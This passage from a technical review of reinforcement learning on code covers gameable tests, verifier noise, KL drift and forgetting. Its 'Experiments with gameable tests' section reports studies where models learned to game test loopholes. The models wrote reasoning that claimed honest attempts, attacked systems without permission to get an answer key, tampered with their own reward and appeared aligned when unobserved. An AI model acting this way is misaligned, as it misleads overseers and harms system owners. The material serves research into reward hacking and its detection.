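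Both are benchmarks rather than training data, so the audits don't measure the error rate of the tests that developers train on. They do suggest what flawed tests would reward. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. If such a test were used as a training reward, it would favour remembering the original fix.

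### Experiments with gameable tests

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on its coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. They used Anthropic's models and training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

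Researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming contest problems. They kept only problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5 percent of them, and deliberately left three loopholes in the software that ran the tests. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. They trained each model with β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

All four models learned to game the tests in most of these settings, with or without a penalty. This fits the calculation above, since describing the loopholes makes gaming more likely and choosing hard problems makes honest success rare. Golechha and colleagues found that harder problems helped produce gaming more consistently, but did not report testing difficulty alone.

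In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from some 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, rather than from the prompt. The two Olmo models learned to game the tests, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. To get gaming started in this version, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration with larger groups and a higher upper clipping limit.

The training also affected behaviour outside coding, but unevenly. In the document version, the two Olmo models gave misaligned responses 5.7 to 12.8 percent of the time, averaged over several tests. Most of these responses came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent. On questions from an earlier study by Betley and colleagues, the rate never exceeded 3.5 percent. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than a control trained the same way with the loopholes closed.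 The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, whose control also became slightly more misaligned.

As a side effect of the KL penalty (β = 0.02), the larger Olmo model's written reasoning more often described an honest attempt while the model gamed the tests. This may be because the penalty applies to every unusual token, so ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a short gaming program is penalised less than open reasoning about the trick.

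In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the size of Anthropic's Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be gameable. The model learned to game them, and in simulated security exercises it attacked systems without permission to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

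The trained model appeared aligned in situations without a visible grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the change. The before-and-after comparison lacks the smaller study's control, in which the loopholes were closed, so it can't separate the effect of gaming from that of a long training run. Together, the two studies make it plausible that gaming itself can change behavior outside the training tasks, but they don't establish how often it does.

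### Building stronger tests

Better tests lower g without making correct programs rarer. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, build tests around programs that are almost right. Their method, RobustTests, has five steps:

1. A language model writes many faulty solutions to a problem, and the method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all.
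2. A language model sees these faulty programs and writes new tests that should make at least one of them fail.
3. A checking program discards test inputs that break the rules of the problem.
4. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the method keeps only tests that catch at least one faulty program.
5. The method groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks tests from every group.

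Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty to train Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems. Every comparison used about 40 tests per problem.

| Tests and reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Existing tests, binary reward | 65.41 |
| New tests without the selection step | 66.82 |
| Selection step without new tests | 66.91 |
| Both | 67.84 |
| Both, with partial credit | 68.39 |

The number of tests was the same throughout, so the gain came from choosing tests that catch different mistakes. The gain is small, however, and the comparison gives only one score per setting. Zhang and colleagues measured success on new problems rather than the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so the evidence that the tests reduced false accepts is indirect. The faulty programs also contained ordinary errors rather than attempts to exploit the tests, and tests that catch more of these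 errors don't necessarily close a loophole in the software that runs the tests.

The stronger tests also rejected some correct programs. The checking program removed about 30 percent of the generated tests, but a manual inspection found that about 10 percent of the remaining tests were invalid. If invalid tests were spread at random and correct programs always failed them, only 1.5 percent of problems with 40 tests would have no invalid tests, so a correct program would almost never earn a binary reward.

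Partial credit reduces this problem. A program receives a reward of 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes. Partial credit raised the score by 1.19 points when the tests had not been checked for validity and by 0.55 when they had, which suggests that it helps more when more tests are invalid. Passing every test is still by far the best outcome, since a program that passes 39 of 40 receives less than 0.1.

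### Random errors and exploitable errors

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate quite inaccurate verifiers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with deliberate errors in the test results, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they selected each group of programs with probability p and reversed every test result in the selected groups.

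Without errors, the model scored 0.890 on validation problems. It stayed within one point of that score with error rates up to 20 percent, lost about two points at 30 percent, and did much worse at 40 percent. The runs varied enough that the true loss at 20 percent could be nearly three points.

Reversing all the test results in a group changes each reward r to 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. Training tolerates reversals at p = 0.2 because the average push on the model is still in the right direction, at 60 percent of its usual strength.

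Errors that affect programs in the same group differently seem to do more harm. The table shows each run's best validation score. All four kinds of random error occur at a rate of 10 percent, and most settings have only one or two runs.

| Verifier | Best score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.487 |
| No errors | 0.900 |
| All results reversed for a whole group | 0.891 |
| One test reversed for a whole group | 0.893 |
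| All tests reversed for one program | 0.864 |
| Single results reversed | 0.854 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model predicting the test results | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model predicting the test results | 0.704 |

These random errors differ from exploitable ones because the model can't learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time they gave the model a problem, and they note that this doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots.

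*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which also studies code training with noisy test results, describes such errors with two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct program, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is how much more reward a correct program receives on average than a wrong one. If TPR is 80 percent and FPR is 20 percent, J is 0.6, and training still favours correct programs.

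This logic fails for a gaming program because the verifier accepts it every time. With a TPR of 80 percent, its average reward is 0.2 higher than a correct program's, however low the overall FPR is. An error rate measured before training can therefore be very misleading. In the example where the base model solves a task once in a million samples, the verifier wrongly accepts only 0.01 percent of the base model's programs, but 99 percent of the filtered model's programs are wrong.

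In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found similar tolerance outside code. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with rewards from language-model judges, and compared each judge with stronger reference models. Cheap judges often gave nearly the best results, and judges that agreed more closely with the reference models did not always produce better models.

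In one exception, two judges with similar agreement scores led to different training results. Qwen3-8B, trained with a copy of itself as the judge, ended up below its untrained score on medical questions. The judge's agreement score (F1, which combines false accepts and false rejects) was about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B had about the same agreement score, yet training with it as the judge gave one of the best results. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the results are consistent with the model being able to exploit the Qwen3-8B judge's errors and not Gemma's.

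### Why drift is a poor alarm

A developer might hope to notice gaming as a jump in drift, but one direction of KL divergence barely registers new behavior. Li and colleagues consider a trained model that writes gaming programs with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the base model:

π = (1 − ε) · a + ε · h

where h is the distribution of gaming programs. Every program's probability under π is at least (1 − ε) times its probability under a, so ln(a(y)/π(y)) never exceeds −ln(1 − ε). KL(a‖π), which averages this quantity, can't exceed it either. For small ε, the limit is about ε itself, no matter how strange the new programs are. KL(π‖a) has no such limit, because its average includes the gaming programs.

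The table gives both divergences if gaming reaches a certain share and all other programs keep their relative probabilities.

| Gaming after training | KL(a‖π) | KL(π‖a) if the base model games once in 10,000 samples | KL(π‖a) if it games once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.9 | 8.5 |

Li and colleagues use KL(π‖a) as a warning sign. They train a separate model on each reward for 300 steps and trust the reward that causes the least drift per token. In their code experiments with two models, the reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds caused 16 and 21 times as much drift as the test reward. The ratios were only 5 and 13 when measured by KL(a‖π).

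The method compares different rewards, so it can't separate gaming from honest success when both earn the same test reward. It also depends on measuring drift per token. In one mathematics experiment, a reward for short answers caused 3.47 nats of drift per token, compared with 0.29 for a reward for correct answers. But the short answers shrank to about nine tokens, so each drifted by about 31 nats in total. If answers under the correctness reward averaged 300 tokens, each would have drifted by 87 nats, which reverses the ranking.

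Even KL(π‖a) can easily miss gaming in a single run. Batjargal and Tomuro's GRPO-only run drifted by about 0.43 nats per program, if their figures are per token. Gaming in 5 percent of programs would add only 0.26 nats if the base model already did it once in 10,000 samples. Large drift doesn't prove gaming either. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, learning to solve it every time takes 4.6 nats, which is more than the 2.3 nats it takes to game a problem every time when the base model games it once in 10 attempts.

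A more direct check is to run the accepted programs on extra tests not used in the reward. If many programs fail, the training tests are accepting wrong programs or the extra tests are rejecting correct ones. The extra tests must also run on separate software, since a program that exploits a loophole in shared software could pass both sets.

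## How does this compare with the shift that other rewards cause, and what does it cost elsewhere?

With a KL penalty, the optimum for any reward is the base model reweighted by exp(reward/β). A binary reward gives all accepted programs the same top score, so the reward can't increase once every output passes, and the optimum's KL divergence from the base model never exceeds −ln A₁. A graded reward, such as a network's rating of quality, may always score some rarer program higher, in which case the optimum keeps moving as the penalty shrinks.

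If the base model earns a binary reward 56 percent of the time, the reward's standard deviation σ is 0.50. For comparison, suppose a graded reward follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Tilting that curve raises its mean by σ²/β, leaves its width unchanged and causes a drift of σ²/(2β²).

| β | Gain in binary reward | Drift (nats) | Gain in graded reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
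| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2.46 | 12.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 4.93 | 49 |

Under a strong penalty, the two rewards cause almost the same shift. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 does not visibly change the binary optimum, but with the graded reward it doubles the gain and quadruples the drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards, no policy with drift K can gain more than σ√(2K). The graded optimum in the table gains exactly this maximum.

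A real model's reward can't keep rising as it would under a bell curve, because some program has the highest score. If only one program has it, the drift can rise to −ln of that program's base probability, which is 15.4 nats for a program of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. Partial credit for tests doesn't raise the limit by itself, because every program that passes all the tests still shares the highest score and the cap remains −ln A₁. A bonus for speed, like the one Baronio and colleagues used for graphics programs, breaks the tie, so the drift can exceed −ln A₁.

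### Drift under learned reward models

The standard measurements of this shift date from when most large models learned from human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimize a model against an imperfect reward before the results get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements this takes, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

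The proxy score kept rising with drift, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖a), the gold score fitted these curves, where u and v are constants fitted separately for each method:

best-of-n: R = d · (u − v · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (u − v · ln d)

The best-of-n score peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the drift. The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(u/v − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's drift. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

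Reinforcement learning took far more drift than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of drift. Gao and colleagues conclude that drift is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized, since a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

In their experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given drift but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Larger proxies and more training data helped more than the penalty did. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

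Later work extended the curves to *direct alignment* methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model and so might not have shown the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic function of the drift.

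Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gold score. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gold score grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a range over which √(ln M) rises by only 40 percent. Their rule implies that the drift a developer can safely allow grows with ln M, so doubling the data allows about 0.7 nats more drift.

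The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy, the √(ln M) fit explains 99.2 percent of the variance and the ln M fit explains 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, ln M fits that proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so they did not test the rule under reinforcement learning.

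### What carries over to tests

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the gold score falls behind the proxy. First, if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, selection partly favors answers whose noise happens to be high. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy, but under their assumptions about the noise it still rises. Second, optimization moves the model toward unusual answers, where the proxy is no longer accurate. They think this second effect causes most of the decline in the gold score.

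The first effect has a close counterpart in test rewards. Suppose the base model writes correct programs 50 percent of the time and wrong programs that pass 6 percent of the time. The tilted distribution keeps these two in proportion, so

true success rate = μ · 0.50/0.56

where μ is the validity rate. At 90 percent validity, 80 percent of programs are correct, and at 100 percent validity, 89 percent are. The gap between the pass rate and true correctness widens, but true correctness never falls. If a model follows the ideal optimum of a binary reward as β shrinks, its curve has no downturn at all, because no accepted program scores higher than another.

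A learned reward model, by contrast, may give its highest scores to bad answers, and then even the optimal policy gets worse as the penalty shrinks.

A downturn under a test reward has to come from changes in the mix of accepted programs, as with the shortcuts in the previous section. It depends on the path of training, so there is no reason to expect the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022, or a peak at a predictable amount of drift. They expected those curves to stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate the reward.

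### Does drift predict forgetting?

Training on one task can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that drift on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it drifts less.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a binary reward and no KL penalty. The supervised runs on mathematics and chemistry used correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting in the language models, they used six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement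 learning and supervised training at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised training weakened them as it improved performance on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

They needed hundreds of fully trained runs to find out which quantity predicts forgetting, so they used a very small network. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training then taught it to answer an image of an even digit with any even digit, and an odd one with any odd digit, so that many different answers were correct, as with programs. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained.

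| Measure on the new task | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL(a‖π), base model first | 96% |
| KL(π‖a), trained model first | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Size of weight changes, three measures | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 52–55% |

In the language models, KL(a‖π) explained 71 percent. It makes sense that the base-first direction does best, because it rises when the model stops writing what it used to write. But it barely rises when a model learns to game tests, so a model with a low value may still have learned bad habits.

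Shenfeld and colleagues also tested why reinforcement learning drifts less. On the chemistry task, a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct samples behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that did use wrong answers behaved like supervised training. The smaller drift came from on-policy data, meaning samples drawn from the current model.

### A flat objective and a nearby solution

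*RL's Razor* is named for the claim that reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the base model. Without a KL penalty, however, the objective does not favor closer solutions. If the claim holds, the preference for them must come from the training procedure.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it does. They describe training with a binary reward as a repetition of two steps:

1. Keep the accepted outputs of the current model. This gives the filtered version of that model, the closest fully valid distribution to it.
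2. Fit the model to those outputs.

They prove that the repetition ends at the fully valid policy with the least KL(π‖a) among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't belong to this class. The proof also assumes that the model fits the accepted outputs completely in each round, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Two further conditions conflict if taken literally, because every policy must give every output some probability, yet one policy must never produce a rejected output.

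The assumption that matters most is that the model fits the accepted outputs completely before it draws new ones. A policy-gradient step fits them only partly. An earlier calculation, with one adjustable weight θ per program, showed that the more probable of two accepted programs then becomes even more probable relative to the other. The table applies this to the five-program example, in which the verifier accepts A, B and C. For each of these, e^(−θ) starts at 1/a(y) and falls at the same speed. It reaches zero first for A, which started as the most probable, so A ends up with all the probability.

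| Validity | A, B and C as shares of accepted programs | Drift (nats) | Least possible drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, the base model | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 63%, 31%, 6% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 84%, 14%, 2% | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 100%, the limit of endless training | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.27 | 0.58 |

Up to 90 percent validity, training stays close to the nearest solution, as *RL's Razor* predicts. The last few percentage points take many more steps, during which the mix of accepted programs moves well away from the base model's. The theorem doesn't apply to this example because the fitting errors don't add up to a finite total. The example is only a guide to real networks, but it may explain why both views can fit the evidence. A run that stops early can appear to change the model little, while a longer run on the same problems can end with the model repeating a few programs.

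Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning doesn't quite reach the nearest solution. For the digit task, they could calculate the filtered model for every image, and they used it to generate labels for supervised training. The network trained on those labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but drift predicted forgetting less well. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. After each run they tested the model on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety benchmarks. SFT means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, while Self-SFT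 uses the model's own correct answers from before training. Each cell shows the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, followed by KL(a‖π).

| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9; 52.4 | 34.6; 39.3 | 25.3; 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2; 61.1 | 28.9; 48.4 | 24.2; 1254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6; 2.6 | 0.3; 4.1 | −0.6; 70.6 |
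| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0; 25.0 | 14.0; 3.0 | 19.5; 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2; 47.8 | 11.9; 9.2 | 29.5; 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6; 1.5 | 0.5; 0.4 | 0.9; 34.9 |

GRPO had the smallest drift and the smallest loss in every column. In four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, however, the one that drifted further forgot less. Over all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between drift and forgetting was 0.52, so drift accounted for 27 percent of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues report 71 percent for their own language models.

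The figures are not fully comparable, because 0.52 measures a straight-line relation and the other fit allowed a curve. Mixing tasks probably lowered the correlation too. GRPO drifted by 34.9 on arithmetic with almost no loss, while Self-SFT drifted by 3.0 on general knowledge and lost 14 points. If the drift figures are totals per answer, long arithmetic answers would raise them without implying more damage.

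The Self-SFT results are harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. The model's own correct answers are samples from the filtered model, the distribution that produced the least forgetting in the digit experiment, yet training language models on them caused heavy forgetting. This is probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, and a large network can learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they were drawn from. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers generated new answers at the start of every epoch. Training toward a nearby distribution is therefore not enough to prevent heavy forgetting if the model sees only a small, fixed sample of it.

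Something other than the KL penalty protected the models, since GRPO had similar gains and losses with the penalty (β = 0.05) or without it, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

### Where to measure the drift

Both studies measured drift on prompts from the new task, which is convenient but indirect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting depends on how the model's answers change on the old tasks. They prove a limit that, for a reward between 0 and 1, comes to

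change in the old task's success rate ≤ √( KL(old‖new) / 2 )

with the KL measured per answer on prompts from the old task. A drift of 0.02 nats there can cost at most 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the formula no longer limits the loss. Drift on the new task says something about forgetting only if the two tasks are similar enough.

In one study, reinforcement learning did cause forgetting. The study trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. It used tasks unfamiliar to the models because earlier studies had often used benchmarks old enough to have been in the models' original training data. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies only to prompts from the current task, did not reduce the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

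### Forgetting after training on code

Unlike the studies above, *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used code as the new task. It compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model receives extra feedback and supplies a target for every token the model writes. Both methods train the model on its own samples. The table shows accuracy after training on coding alone. The averages cover eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, tool use, logic and general knowledge.

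| Training on code | Coding test | LiveCodeBench | Average of the other eight | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 46.7% | 64.1% | |
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.8% | 64.4% | 0.8 points |
| Self-distillation, fixed teacher | 64.2% | 60.1% | 67.2% | 2.7 points |
| Self-distillation, moving teacher | 62.1% | 58.5% | 65.6% | 4.6 points |

GRPO on code barely lowered the model's scores on other tasks, but it also improved its coding very little. GRPO on mathematics raised both coding scores by more, to 60.7 and 52.9 percent. The loss on other tasks may therefore have been small only because GRPO on code hardly changed the model. Self-distillation improved coding much more and even raised the average on other tasks, though it lowered the score on a set of difficult science questions.

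The difference grew when Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding one after another. The model trained with GRPO ended above the starting model in every category. Self-distillation with a fixed teacher lowered the tool-use score from 48.9 percent before any training to 9.9 percent, and with a moving teacher the model collapsed during the third stage. Self-distillation also changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did. On-policy data alone therefore doesn't prevent forgetting. The kind of update also matters, because a target for every token can change the model much more than a single pass-or-fail reward per answer.

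Training on a narrow code task could also weaken a model's general programming ability. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write solvers for optimization problems, with most of the reward based on solution quality. The trained model reportedly kept its general Python ability on HumanEval and MBPP. Batjargal and Tomuro's results are consistent with *RL's Razor*, since HumanEval scores fell only in the runs that drifted most, but the losses were too small to be conclusive.
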